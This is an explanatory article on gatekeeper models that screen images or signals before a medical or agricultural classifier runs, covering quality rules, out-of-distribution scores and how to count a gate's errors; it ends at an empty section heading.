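# Gatekeeper models that screen inputs before a deployed classifier runs

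## What a gatekeeper model does and the errors it can make

A gatekeeper model, or gate, is a model or rule that runs before another model and decides whether each input is fit for that model to judge. One example is used in primary care offices to screen people with diabetes for diabetic retinopathy, a disease of the retina that can cause blindness. A nurse with four hours of training takes two photographs of each retina and submits all four to a program. If the photographs aren't good enough, the program shows "insufficient quality" within seconds, with a hint about whether the camera missed part of the retina or the picture itself is poor. After three failed attempts, the nurse widens the patient's pupils with eyedrops and can try up to three more times. If the last attempt also fails, "insufficient quality" is recorded as the result of the visit.

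IDx-DR was the first diagnostic AI system that US regulators allowed to work without a clinician reading the images. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) describes its protocol, which uses two separate algorithms. An image quality algorithm, the gatekeeper, checks each photograph's retinal area, focus, colour balance and exposure. If the photograph passes, a diagnostic algorithm, the main model, looks for haemorrhages, fatty deposits and other marks of retinopathy. The system can return "disease detected", "disease not detected" or no answer.

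Getting no result is not the same as getting a negative result. The US Food and Drug Administration's summary of the device, reproduced in Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, warns that a patient who gets no result even with widened pupils may have sight-threatening retinopathy or a cataract, and should see an eye specialist.

Machine learning researchers study such systems under the name "reject option", and the idea goes back at least to 1970. In *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021) define the system as a function that takes an input x and returns the main model's output h(x) if the gate's score r(x) is above zero. Otherwise it returns ∅, the symbol for no answer. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) treats ∅ as one more label.

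Hendrickx and colleagues call a gate of this type a "separated rejector", because r takes no information from h. This separation lets a developer put the gate in front of an existing main model and avoid running that model on hopeless inputs. The maker of IDx-DR (now LumineticsCore, according to *Determinants for scalable adoption of autonomous AI*) later built a version for a cheaper handheld camera that takes one image per eye instead of two. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* reports that this version kept essentially the same image quality system. But because a separated gate takes no information from the main model, it cannot learn where that model tends to go wrong.

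A gate can also have more than two outcomes. *SkinAgent AI* (2026) describes a skincare app whose gate can pass a face photograph, fail it, or pass it with a warning. When there is a warning, the app words its comments more cautiously.

### Why the main model cannot do this alone

An ordinary classifier has no output for "none of these". In *Classification Performance of a Deep Learning Algorithm for Common Skin Lesions*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested a program for emergency departments that sorts photographs into urticaria (hives), herpes zoster (shingles) and cellulitis. The program would still label a photograph of contact dermatitis, or of a leg with a deep vein thrombosis, as one of the three.

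The network gives each class a raw score. A function called softmax then raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total, so that the results add up to one and look like probabilities. Scores of 4, 0 and 0 give the leading class a probability of about 0.96, and engineers call this highest probability the model's confidence. If all three scores were ten lower, as might happen with a picture that resembles none of the diseases, the probabilities would be the same, because softmax depends only on the gaps between scores. For this reason, Chen, Xiao and Fang (2026), in *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns*, call its output a relative score, which picks out the best of the available classes but does not guarantee that any of them fits.

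Strange inputs often produce large gaps between a classifier's scores. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved that this can happen in a very common type of neural network, which applies a different linear function in each region of its input space. Far enough out in a given direction, a single linear function applies, so the gaps usually keep growing with distance and the confidence approaches one.

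*A knee cannot have lung disease* (2022) describes a chest X-ray classifier that labels an X-ray of a knee as lung disease. In *Stress testing reveals gaps in clinic readiness* (2021), Young, Fernandez and colleagues trained a network to tell melanoma from ordinary moles, then showed it two other skin growths, actinic and seborrhoeic keratoses. Its confidence on these was lower than on moles, as it should be, but no different from its confidence on melanoma. A confidence cut-off strict enough to stop the unfamiliar growths would therefore have stopped many melanomas too.

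Using a better network does not stop a system from accepting unfamiliar inputs. When Chen and colleagues replaced an older image network with a stronger one in an aircraft classifier, the share of familiar aircraft that the system accepted and named correctly rose from 10% to 50%. But among aircraft types that were missing from the training data and to which the classifier gave a confidence of at least 0.9, the share accepted as familiar also rose, from 48% to 87%.

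Vision-language models, which take a picture and a written question, have a similar weakness. *Rethinking Closed-Ended Medical VLM Evaluation* (2026) tested several of them on yes-or-no medical questions with the image replaced by a black rectangle or left out. Their average confidence stayed around 0.79, compared with 0.90 when they were given a medical image from another case. In *Detect Before You Leap* (2026), the small open model Gemma3-4B reported consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other matter) on the left side of a blank picture. A gate that measured only the variation between pixels blocked the answer because that variation was zero.

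### Three kinds of unsuitable input

A blank image is about the easiest input for a gate to catch. *A Benchmark of Medical Out of Distribution Detection* (Cao, Huang and colleagues, 2020) sorts the inputs that a medical model should not judge into three kinds, and how well a gate can work depends a good deal on which kind it is screening.

Some inputs are unrelated to the task, such as a wrist X-ray or a brain scan given to a chest X-ray model. Others show the right part of the body but were prepared incorrectly. The image may be blurred or have poor contrast, the patient may have stood side-on when the model was trained only on frontal views, or the file may have gone through the wrong processing. Other inputs are correctly taken images of the right body part that show something, such as a disease, that was absent from the training data.

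Cao and colleagues built a test set of each kind for a model that recognises ten chest conditions. The unrelated set held everyday photographs, images of text, and X-rays of other bones. The wrongly prepared set held chest X-rays taken from other angles and chest X-rays of children. The unseen set held frontal chest X-rays of four conditions left out of the training data, including collapsed lung and enlarged heart. Many detection methods worked on the first two sets, but none did significantly better than chance on the unseen conditions across the repeated trials. A frontal X-ray of a collapsed lung is in nearly every respect a normal, well-taken chest X-ray, so it gives little signal to a detector that measures how unusual the whole image is.

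Unseen conditions can also account for many cases together, because there are so many rare skin diseases. *Does Your Medical Image Classifier Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Roy and Ren, 2022) mentions a dermatology study in which hundreds of rare conditions together made up around 20% of the cases.

The kinds of unsuitable input are not sharply distinct, because whether an input is unsuitable depends on the main model. Cao and colleagues group the children's X-rays with wrongly prepared images, although the X-rays may have been taken correctly. *Out-of-distribution Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (Hong, Yue and colleagues, 2024) treats a child's X-ray as coming from a new patient group, which seems the better description. The same X-ray would be a suitable input for a model trained on children's X-rays.

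People do some of the screening. According to the FDA's summary of IDx-DR, users should not submit images of anything other than the retina, so the camera operator is the first check against unrelated inputs.

### Abstention, output checks and drift monitoring

Three other safeguards do similar work, and writers often run them together with gates.

In abstention, the main model runs first, and the system withholds its answer if the model's confidence falls below a threshold. Hendrickx and colleagues call this a "dependent rejector", and they separate two reasons for withholding an answer. In an ambiguous case, the input is familiar but the right answer is unclear, as with a rash that could be either of two diseases. In a novel case, the input is unlike anything in the training data. Abstention works well for ambiguous cases but is less reliable for novel ones, because the model's confidence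 can stay high when it should fall, as it did with the keratoses.

The skin study by Lee and colleagues provides a small example of abstention. Their program misclassified 4 of 100 test images. With a confidence threshold of 0.80, it withheld 6 answers, including 2 of the 4 errors. Another error, a case of shingles that the program labelled urticaria, had a recorded confidence of 1.00, and no threshold they tried would have caught it. The test conditions were also favourable, because every image showed one of the three diseases that the program was built to recognise.

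Gates and abstention can be hard to tell apart, since some gates compute their score from the main model's internal features or even its confidence. Such a score counts as a gate if its purpose is to judge the input. High uncertainty alone does not show that an input is unsuitable because, as Hong and colleagues point out, it can just as well come from a hard but familiar case. Asking a model directly whether the input is suitable is not a safe substitute. In one example from *Detect Before You Leap*, Gemma3-4B classed an irrelevant picture as related to the medical question and then described pneumonia in it.

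Output checks examine what the main model has produced. *Deep Learning for Cardiac Image Segmentation* gives the example of a program that scores the quality of a heart outline traced on a scan by another program, and alerts the user when the outline looks wrong. Such a check can catch failures on good inputs, which a gatekeeper cannot. It works best when the output has some structure to inspect, because a heart outline can be visibly wrong, while a label such as "disease detected" looks the same whether or not it is correct.

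Drift monitoring tracks changes across many inputs. Suppose a clinic buys a new camera and its photographs become slightly darker. Each photograph may still pass the gate, but the average over a month shows that the main model now receives different images from those it was trained on. A drift monitor would alert the clinic that the system needs re-testing, but it would not block individual photographs. The gate can also help detect drift, because a refusal rate that doubles within a few weeks is a sign of it.

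### The gate's errors and how to count them

A gate can make a false refusal, turning away an input that the main model could have judged properly, or a false admission, letting through an input that it should have refused. The table gives an invented example in which a gate screens 1,000 inputs, 100 of them unsuitable.

| | Gate admits | Gate refuses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suitable input | 840 (correct) | 60 (false refusals) | 900 |
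| Unsuitable input | 10 (false admissions) | 90 (correct) | 100 |
| Total | 850 | 150 | 1,000 |

The gate refuses one in fifteen suitable inputs and admits one in ten unsuitable ones. Its coverage, the share of all inputs that the main model answers, is 85%. Coverage alone is a poor measure of a gate's quality, because a gate that refused 15% of inputs at random would have the same coverage but would refuse 135 suitable inputs and admit 85 unsuitable ones.

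The share of refusals that are mistakes depends as much on the mix of inputs as on the gate. In the table, 60 of the 150 refusals, or 40%, are mistakes. At a clinic with a skilled photographer, where only 20 inputs in 1,000 are unsuitable, the same gate would refuse 18 of those along with about 65 good ones. Nearly four in five of its refusals would then be mistakes, and staff might understandably learn to ignore it.

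Whether 90 correct refusals justify 60 false ones depends on how much harm each kind of error does. For skin images, Roy and Ren suggest a penalty of one point when the model names a familiar disease for a condition it never learned, and half a point when it withholds an answer it could have given. If we apply these penalties to the table and ignore the main model's mistakes on suitable inputs, the total is 40 points with the gate, 100 with no gate and 152.5 with the lottery. A bad enough gate is therefore worse than none. Roy and Ren call their numbers simplifications, and a false refusal that sends a frail patient on a second journey may well deserve a penalty of more than half a point.

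Papers on real systems often omit the figures needed to fill in such a table. *SkinAgent AI*, for example, reports no false acceptance or false rejection rate for its photograph gate.

The usual measures for the main model are sensitivity, the share of diseased cases it flags, and specificity, the share of healthy cases it clears. In the IDx-DR trial, the system flagged 173 of 198 patients who had more than mild retinopathy, a sensitivity of 87.4%, and cleared 556 of 621 who did not, a specificity of 89.5%. Both figures exclude patients whom the gate refused. The same measures can describe a gate, with sensitivity as the share of unsuitable inputs it flags and specificity as the share of suitable inputs it clears. The invented gate would have a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 93%.

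All these figures are for one setting of the gate. Most gates produce a score, and moving the threshold reduces one type of error but increases the other. To compare scores without fixing a threshold, researchers use the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen unsuitable input scores higher than a randomly chosen suitable one. Suppose three unsuitable inputs score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and four suitable ones score 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The unsuitable input scores higher in eleven of the twelve possible pairs, so the AUROC is 11/12, or 0.92. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Roy and Ren's detector for rare skin conditions reached 0.794, so it ranked about one pair in five in the wrong order.

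A clinic cannot work out from an AUROC how many patients it will turn away. Both the AUROC and the overall rate of false admissions average over all unsuitable inputs, so they can hide the worst ones. Chen and colleagues tested a bird classifier on pictures of species it had never learned. With a plain confidence threshold, it accepted 16% of those pictures as familiar birds, but 44% of the ones to which it gave a confidence of at least 0.9. People are most likely to act on these high-confidence answers without checking them.

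## Judging whether an image or signal is readable

A quality gate checks whether an image or signal is clear enough for the main model to read. Some gates are rules that fit in a few lines of code, and others are large general-purpose models that answer questions about a picture.

### Fixed rules

The simplest gates check the file before any model analyzes the image. A rule can require a certain format, a minimum number of pixels or a full set of views, such as the four photographs that IDx-DR needs. These rules are quick and always give the same answer for the same file, but a completely blurred photograph can pass all of them.

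To catch blur, a common rule uses the Laplacian, which compares each pixel with its four neighbours. If I(x, y) is the brightness of the pixel in column x and row y, then

L(x, y) = I(x+1, y) + I(x−1, y) + I(x, y+1) + I(x, y−1) − 4·I(x, y)

L is zero where the brightness is constant or changes steadily, and far from zero at a sharp edge. The gate computes L across the image and takes the variance of the results, which is their average squared distance from their mean. Sharp images tend to have a high variance, so the gate rejects any image whose variance is below a cutoff.

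The table shows this calculation for a tiny image with three identical rows of six pixels, dark on the left and light on the right. Only the four inner pixels of the middle row have all four neighbours. We blur the image by replacing each inner pixel with half its own value plus a quarter of the value on each side.

| Image | Brightness along each row | L at the four inner pixels | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
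| Sharp | 20, 20, 20, 52, 52, 52 | 0, 32, −32, 0 | 512 |
| Blurred | 20, 20, 28, 44, 52, 52 | 8, 8, −8, −8 | 64 |
| Equally blurred, more contrast | 20, 20, 40, 80, 100, 100 | 20, 20, −20, −20 | 400 |

Wei, Yao and colleagues (2026) use this rule in *Fair-Eye Net*, a system for detecting glaucoma, a disease that damages the optic nerve. They chose a cutoff of 100 by trying values on a validation set (images kept apart from the training data). That cutoff would accept the sharp image in the table and reject the blurred second one, but it would also accept the third, which is just as blurred, because contrast raises the score. A cutoff chosen for one camera may therefore be wrong for another. In Fair-Eye Net, photographs that pass go to the main model, which runs 15 times with small random changes. If the results vary too much, the system withholds its answer and flags the case for manual examination.

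Random noise raises the score too. If noise changes each pixel independently with a standard deviation of σ, it adds 20σ² to the variance, because the squares of the formula's five weights (1, 1, 1, 1 and −4) add up to 20. If σ is 3 grey levels out of 255, a photograph of a blank wall would score about 180 and pass. *Robust Shape from Focus via Multiscale Directional Dilated Laplacian and Recurrent Network* (2025) compared ways of finding the focus setting at which each point in a scene is sharpest. On images with added noise, the standard Laplacian did worse than versions that also compare pixels further apart.

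*Image-based Detection of Segment Misalignment in Multi-mirror Satellites using Transfer Learning* (2024) describes the Laplacian rule as fast but less effective than slower methods such as the Fourier transform, which separates the coarse patterns in an image from the fine ones. Neither method accounts for what the picture shows, so a sharp photograph of an eyelid would pass both checks.

### Classifiers trained on people's judgements

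A formula for blur will not detect a shadow across half the retina. It is often easier to have people label many photographs by quality and train a network to predict the labels than to write separate rules for shadows and haze. The network returns a score for each quality level.

Vidal-Alaball, Arocas Bonache and colleagues tested one of these gates in *Clinical validation of artificial intelligence algorithms* (2026). The gate is part of UPRETINA, a system that checks photographs from primary care centres in Catalonia for five eye conditions. The gate sorts photographs into low, medium and high quality and rejects the low ones. It identified gradable photographs with 93% sensitivity and 91% specificity, so it rejected about 7% of the gradable photographs and accepted about 9% of the ungradable ones.

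The gate also needs little computation. It has 3.2 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and takes 38 milliseconds per photograph, while UPRETINA's glaucoma network has 87.5 million and takes 906 milliseconds. An even smaller network checks whether the photograph shows a left or a right eye. It takes about 10 milliseconds and made no mistakes in the study.

Other gates work pixel by pixel. In *Performance of a Retinal Imaging Camera With On-Device Intelligence for Primary Care*, Silvestrini, Lui and colleagues (2025) describe a camera made by their employer, Verily. Its gate estimates the probability that each pixel shows the retina without darkness, glare, blur or haze, and combines the estimates into one score. If the score does not exceed a fixed cutoff, the camera prompts the operator to take another picture. Three ophthalmologists judged by majority vote whether each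 of 343 photographs from the camera was gradable.

| | Gradable | Ungradable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate admits | 292 | 1 | 293 |
| Gate refuses | 30 | 20 | 50 |

The gate rejected 50 photographs, including 20 of the 21 that ophthalmologists had judged ungradable and 30 that they had judged gradable. Silvestrini and colleagues argue that the 30 wrong rejections may not matter much, because retaking a picture on the spot is easy. That is reasonable while the patient is still at the camera, but less so for photographs sent from elsewhere.

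### Wrong objects and wrong views

Automated visual evaluation is a program that looks for early signs of cancer in photographs of the cervix. Without a quality check, it gives a prediction for any image, according to *The development of “automated visual evaluation” for cervical cancer screening*. It would therefore give one even for a sharp photograph of the wrong thing.

Guo, Xue and colleagues (2020), in *Ensemble Deep Learning for Cervix Image Selection*, built an early gate for this program out of three networks. One draws boxes around anything that looks like a cervix and rejects the image if no box scores high enough. Another is trained only on cervix photographs. It turns each photograph into a point, and training fits the points into the smallest possible sphere, so an image that lands far from the centre probably shows something else. The third is an ordinary classifier trained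 on cervix photographs and everyday pictures. Because the three scores are on different scales, the gate uses a majority vote of the networks' decisions.

They tested the gate on smartphone photographs from Tanzania, of which 30,151 showed a cervix and 1,816 did not. It was right 91.6% of the time, rejecting 93.5% of the unrelated images and accepting 90% of the cervix photographs. The voting added little, since the box-drawing network alone was right 91.1% of the time.

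The test was also easier for the gate than clinical use would be. To balance the two groups, Guo and colleagues split the cervix photographs into ten parts and tested each part with all the unrelated images, which then made up more than a third of the test, compared with less than 6% of the full collection. At the same error rates on the full collection, the gate would reject about 3,000 cervix photographs to catch 1,700 unrelated images. It would be right about 90% of the time, compared with 94% for a gate that admitted everything.

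The box-drawing network wrongly accepted hand-drawn sketches of a cervix, which health workers had probably used for training. Many of the cervix photographs it refused were blurred, dark or partly blocked, and Guo and colleagues count these refusals as useful because an expert would not normally rely on such pictures. *Design of the HPV-automated visual evaluation (PAVE) study* describes a later project that uses separate networks to find the cervix and to judge image quality. The first network draws a box around the cervix on the screen, which helps the health worker centre the picture.

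Doctors' photographs of skin can also contain clothes, rings and office furniture. *Implementation of artificial intelligence algorithms for melanoma screening* (Giavina-Bianchi, de Sousa and colleagues, 2021) describes a filter for such photographs in Brazil. The filter turns each photograph into 1,024 numbers and is trained to make these numbers similar for photographs of the same type. For a new photograph, it finds the five training photographs with the closest numbers and uses them to choose one of seven labels. Only photographs labelled "ideal" go on to the main model. The other six labels are for common artefacts and body parts.

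The filter was 92% accurate, but it excluded many photographs of faces, hands, feet and scalps, where the main model had trouble locating the growth to be classified. Excluding these photographs may prevent wrong answers, but skin cancer is common on the face and scalp because they get so much sun. The filter's high accuracy on its own labels therefore does not show that the whole system is useful for patients with growths there.

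A simple rule could screen chest X-rays using the label in the file that marks the view as frontal or lateral (from the side). Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Designing a computer-assisted diagnosis system for cardiomegaly detection and radiology report generation*, found that this label was missing from 4.2% of the 377,100 X-rays in a public collection and wrong in another 0.3%. Their main model needs a frontal view because it compares the width of the heart with the width of the lungs, so they trained a network to recognise the view from the picture instead. It was right for 99.4% of 2,000 test images.

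Training their quality gate was harder because unreadable X-rays are rare. Zhu and colleagues found only 22 when they checked 75,216 images by hand. For training, they made 500 artificial bad images by cropping, distorting and adding noise. They then tested the gate on 20 real unreadable X-rays and 1,000 normal ones. Its accuracy was 99.2%, but a gate that admitted everything would have scored 98%. It caught 17 of the 20 bad images (85%), but the sample is too small to give a precise rate. The gate also relied heavily on the edges of the image, so Zhu and colleagues warn that it may miss some types of fault.

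### Vision-language models as gates

A general-purpose vision-language model can act as a gate without training on quality labels. A developer writes the checks in words and sends them to the model with each photograph. Ganesh, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2026), in *Configurable Multi-Stage Vision Pipeline for Crop Disease and Pest Diagnosis*, studied such a gate in FarmerChat, a service that advises small-scale farmers who send in photographs of sick crops. OpenAI's GPT-4o runs ten checks in one call. Six cover technical quality (motion blur, focus, lighting, colour balance, resolution and noise). The other four cover content (whether there is a plant, what fills most of the frame, whether something blocks the view, and which way the picture is turned).

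In five requests that the team measured, the call took 6.2 to 8.2 seconds, longer than the diagnosis itself, and cost 1.06 to 1.32 US cents. GPT-4o rejected 46.8% of the 821,787 photographs it judged. The service cannot adjust how strict the model is, because the model returns only a pass or a fail for each check. It rejected 45% of all the photographs that farmers in India submitted, compared with 18% in Kenya.

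Ganesh and colleagues want to replace GPT-4o with a small gate that copies its decisions. They trained and tuned five candidates on about 23,000 photographs and compared them with GPT-4o on 4,999 others. The F1 score in the table is 2PR/(P + R), where P is the share of photographs refused by the candidate that GPT-4o also refused, and R is the share of photographs refused by GPT-4o that the candidate also refused.

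| Candidate gate | F1 | Median time per image | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV3-small, a network designed for phones | 86.9% | 12 ms | 2.42 MB |
| Decision trees combined with a tiny network | 83.8% | 78 ms | 1.85 MB |
| Decision trees using blur, exposure and contrast | 83.1% | 91 ms | 1.29 MB |
| Tiny network | 81.0% | 2 ms | 0.56 MB |
| Fixed thresholds for blur, exposure and contrast | 76.6% | 22 ms | almost 0 |

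The best copy is about 500 times faster than GPT-4o and has no fee per image. The fixed thresholds came last, partly because blur and contrast measurements cannot show whether the picture contains a plant. MobileNetV3 copied the plant check best, with an F1 of 92.2%, and the focus check worst, with 74.8%.

GPT-4o sometimes gives different answers for the same photograph, which limits how closely any copy can match it. In an invented example, its answer never changes for 70% of photographs, and it refuses each of the others with a probability of 0.6. The best possible copy would refuse all of these borderline photographs and match GPT-4o on 0.70 + 0.30 × 0.6 = 88% of photographs. GPT-4o would match its own earlier answers on only 0.70 + 0.30 × (0.6² + 0.4²) = 85.6%. A copy with less than 90% agreement may therefore already be close to the best possible. Ganesh and colleagues set a target F1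 of 88%, and they suggest that GPT-4o's inconsistency may explain why their best model fell about one point short.

Even if the copy agreed closely with GPT-4o, it could still be wrong. If GPT-4o refuses usable photographs, the copy learns to refuse them too. Ganesh and colleagues have not yet measured how many of the refused photographs were usable, so the 46.8% refusal rate could reflect bad photographs or an overly strict gate. Agronomists would need to review a sample of them to find out. The copy produces a score, so the service could then adjust its threshold.

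The team also trained a small vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-4B, to diagnose the crop and generate a request for a better photograph in the same step. Its requests are specific, such as a close-up of the inside of a maize plant to look for larvae. It requested another photograph in 57.5% of test cases. In one group where it had already identified both the crop and the problem correctly, it did so in 1,288 of 2,452 cases. An agronomist might want the second picture before recommending a treatment, although taking it means more work for the farmer.

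### Heart recordings from watches

Some smartwatches can record an electrocardiogram (ECG), a trace of the heart's electrical activity. Their software checks for atrial fibrillation, an irregular rhythm that can lead to a stroke, and returns a result such as "inconclusive" when it cannot classify the recording. Because the manufacturers keep their algorithms private, outsiders cannot always tell whether a gate rejected the recording or the main model abstained.

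One part of the process, a fixed limit on heart rate, is clearly a gate. Iqhrammullah, Abdullah and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy and interpretability of smartwatch electrocardiogram for early detection of atrial fibrillation*, report that the Apple Watch algorithm cannot read recordings with a heart rate below 50 or above 150 beats per minute. The upper limit is 120 for Samsung's watch and 100 for the Withings ScanWatch. Atrial fibrillation often makes the heart race, so these limits exclude some of the people the software is meant to find.

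Iqhrammullah and colleagues combined 18 studies and found that the algorithms gave inconclusive results for 15% of recordings, or 17% without one outlying study. Trained people could not read 5% of recordings, or 3% without a different outlying study. The Apple Watch had the highest inconclusive rate (20%, compared with 16% for Withings), even though it accepts a wider range of heart rates. Muscle movement and electrical noise may disturb its algorithm more easily.

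In the trial reported in *Patient-Led Smartwatch ECG Follow-Up Strategy After AF Ablation*, Ahluwalia, Abbass and colleagues (2026) gave Apple Watches to people having a procedure to treat atrial fibrillation. Of the first 1,093 recordings patients sent in, the watch left 31.3% unclassified: 14.7% were labelled "inconclusive", 10.9% were labelled "high heart rate", and the rest had a low heart rate or were poor recordings. Heart specialists who read the unclassified recordings found atrial fibrillation in 52% of them.

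Patients were more likely to send in recordings that looked abnormal or unclear, so 31.3% overstates how often the watch fails to classify a recording. The trial's other totals imply that it left about 13% of all recordings unclassified. The specialists' readings show that these gaps can be harmful, at least in people who already have a heart condition. Leaving unclassified recordings out of the results can also make a device look much better than it is. *Wearable Devices for Arrhythmia Detection* describes a test of the Withings watch in which the sensitivity for atrial fibrillation was 77% with every recording counted, and 96% without those the software had labelled "noise" or "other".

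### When people and models disagree

Most of these learned gates are trained to reproduce human judgements of what is readable, and experts do not always agree. Verily's study used the majority vote of three ophthalmologists, so a photograph that only two of them could read received the same label as one that all three could read. A gate trained on such labels cannot learn which cases were close, and another panel might have decided some of those cases differently.

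Experts may also use different criteria from the gate. In one example from Silvestrini and colleagues, the Verily gate rejected a poor photograph that the ophthalmologists could grade because lesions were visible. A clear sign of disease can be enough for a diagnosis even when most of the retina is hidden, but the gate measures only how much of the retina is visible. Conversely, the gate accepted a clear photograph in which the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye, was out of position, and the ophthalmologists called it ungradable.

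People can often read recordings that software cannot. *Atrial Fibrillation and Atrial Flutter Detection Using Deep Learning* describes an early study of the KardiaBand, an ECG strap for the Apple Watch, whose algorithm could not read 57 of 169 recordings. Heart specialists read those 57 with a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 80%. In *Comparative analysis of 6-lead and single-lead consumer-grade electrocardiograms*, only about 1% of recordings from a single-lead device were ungradable, and no recordings were ungradable from a device that records six views of the heart.

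A picture can also look normal to a person and still be misclassified by a network. Some of the cervix photographs that Guo and colleagues used had a green filter, and one of their networks labelled them as something other than a cervix. Fewer than 0.1% of the cervix photographs in its training data had such a filter. A model may also be able to use a picture that a person would reject. An X-ray too noisy for a radiologist to find a small tumour might still be good enough for a program that only measures the width of the heart.

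Developers could avoid relying on human quality labels by running the main model on images with known diagnoses and training the gate to predict which ones the main model gets wrong. The gate would then learn which images this particular model can read. But a model with only two possible answers will get some unreadable images right by luck, so these labels would contain errors too. Developers would also have to relabel the images and retrain the gate whenever they changed the main model.

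## Detecting inputs unlike the training data

A quality gate can admit a sharp, well-lit image of a disease the main model never learned. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is meant to catch such inputs by scoring how much each one differs from the training data. Some scores use the main model's outputs, some use its internal features, and some come from a separate model of the training data. Developers can also train a gate on examples of unsuitable inputs.

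### Scores from the main model's outputs

The simplest score is the main model's own confidence, or maximum softmax probability. If the model gives its K classes the raw scores f₁ to f_K, then

confidence = max over k of e^(f_k) / (e^(f₁) + … + e^(f_K))

The gate refuses inputs with low confidence. But softmax ignores the overall level of the raw scores, so confidence is the same for scores of 4, 0 and 0 as for −6, −10 and −10. The energy score takes the level into account:

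S = log(e^(f₁) + … + e^(f_K))

S is 4.04 for the higher set of raw scores and −5.96 for the lower set, so a threshold on S could refuse the second input and admit the first. (The energy itself is −S.)

Neither score helps when a strange input produces a large raw score, which Hein and colleagues proved can happen far from the training data. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that no change to the formula would fix this. For example, a classifier for cats and dogs may confidently label an aeroplane "cat" if the aeroplane has some feature that separates cats from dogs.

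Li and colleagues tested 14 networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. At thresholds that admitted 95% of familiar photographs, the output-based scores also admitted more than 60% of unfamiliar ones on average. Some ImageNet photographs show several objects, so more than one label is correct and the model's output is appropriately uncertain. The scores separated these photographs from unfamiliar ones poorly, with an AUROC of only about 0.6.

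### Distances between internal features

Before it chooses a label, a network turns each image into a list of numbers called features. A gate can compare the features of a new image, z, with those of the training images. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far z lies from the mean of the nearest class, μ_c, and adjusts for how much the training features vary:

D² = min over c of (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c)

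Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. For two uncorrelated features, the formula for one class becomes D² = d₁²/v₁ + d₂²/v₂, where d₁ and d₂ are the distances from the mean along each feature and v₁ and v₂ are the variances.

Suppose a class has four training images, with features (0, 5), (4, 5), (2, 4) and (2, 6). Their mean is (2, 5). The variance of the first feature is (4 + 4 + 0 + 0)/4 = 2, and the variance of the second is (0 + 0 + 1 + 1)/4 = 0.5. Image A has features (5, 5), so its D² is 3²/2 + 0²/0.5 = 4.5. Image B has features (2, 7), so its D² is 0²/2 + 2²/0.5 = 8.

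| New image | Straight-line distance from the mean | D² | Distance to the nearest training image |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (5, 5) | 3 | 4.5 | 1 |
| B (2, 7) | 2 | 8 | 1 |

B is closer to the mean than A, but its Mahalanobis distance is larger because the training images vary less in that direction. The last column shows a nearest-neighbour score, which cannot separate the two images. Developers often use the distance to the k-th nearest training image, or an average over several neighbours. Nearest-neighbour scores make no assumption about the shape of the data. In tests by Cao and colleagues, one such score offered the best trade-off between speed and performance. However, it requires storing the training images, which is awkward on a small device or when the images are private.

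Distance scores fail when the features don't capture what makes an input unusual. Training rewards a network only for learning features that help separate its own classes. Li and colleagues trained a small network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. The features of dogs and cats overlapped so much that the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.54, barely better than guessing.

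To find out how much of this failure any feature-based score could avoid, researchers trained classifiers on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar photographs. Even with examples of unfamiliar photographs, which a standard OOD score does not have, the classifiers could not fully separate the two groups. For the largest network tested, which was trained on internet-scale data, the AUROC was still more than 0.05 below a perfect score on a difficult set. Using only the most informative combinations of features raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance by more than 0.10 on average, but the best combinations for detecting one kind of unfamiliar photograph made detection of other kinds worse.

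The adjustment for variance can also hide unusual features of an input. In *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained networks to classify skin growths from photographs without ink marks, then added photographs with ink to the test. The Mahalanobis distance detected red ink, which resembles the colour of the growths, much better than black ink. They found a similar pattern in most of the 40 methods they tested. On real photographs of skin, when the ink or colour chart did not resemble the growth, the AUROC fell by an average of 7.1 points out of 100 for feature-based methods and 1.5 points for output-based methods.

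Their explanation is that colour changes mostly move an image's features in directions where the training images already vary a lot. The Mahalanobis distance gives little weight to those directions, as it does for image A in the table. Removing the five directions most sensitive to colour narrowed the gap. The missed marks were harmful because the main model's accuracy was 20 percentage points lower on photographs with purple ink and 9 points lower on those with black ink.

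### Density models

A density model estimates how probable each input is under the distribution that produced the training data, and the gate refuses improbable inputs. A common type is the normalizing flow, a chain of reversible functions that turns the training data into a standard bell-shaped distribution. If g is the whole chain, then

log p(x) = log p_N(g(x)) + log |det J|

where p_N is the density of the bell-shaped distribution and the last term corrects for how much g stretches or squeezes the space around x. Training adjusts g to make the average of log p(x) over the training data as high as possible.

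A very simple image can have a high density without looking like any training image. Suppose a model describes images with 1,000 pixels, each varying independently with mean 0 and variance 1. The density of an image is proportional to e^(−s/2), where s is the sum of its squared pixel values. For a typical training image s is about 1,000, but for a uniform grey image with every pixel at the mean it is 0. The grey image therefore has a density about e^500 times as high as a typical training image, and the gate would admit it. Models of real images are more complicated, but Anthony and colleagues cite earlier research in which density models rated unfamiliar images as more likely than familiar ones because plain backgrounds dominated the calculation.

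Even a perfect density model would not solve this. Li and colleagues point out that a gate must estimate whether an input is more likely to have come from somewhere else, which also depends on what the unsuitable inputs look like. In one example, familiar inputs are numbers from a bell curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and unfamiliar inputs come from the same curve centred on 2. A density model that fits the familiar numbers exactly has an AUROC of about 0.86, because it also rates large negative numbers as unlikely. A model centred far to the left fits the familiar numbers very poorly but has an AUROC of 0.92, because it rates higher numbers as less likely.

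### Classifiers trained on unsuitable inputs

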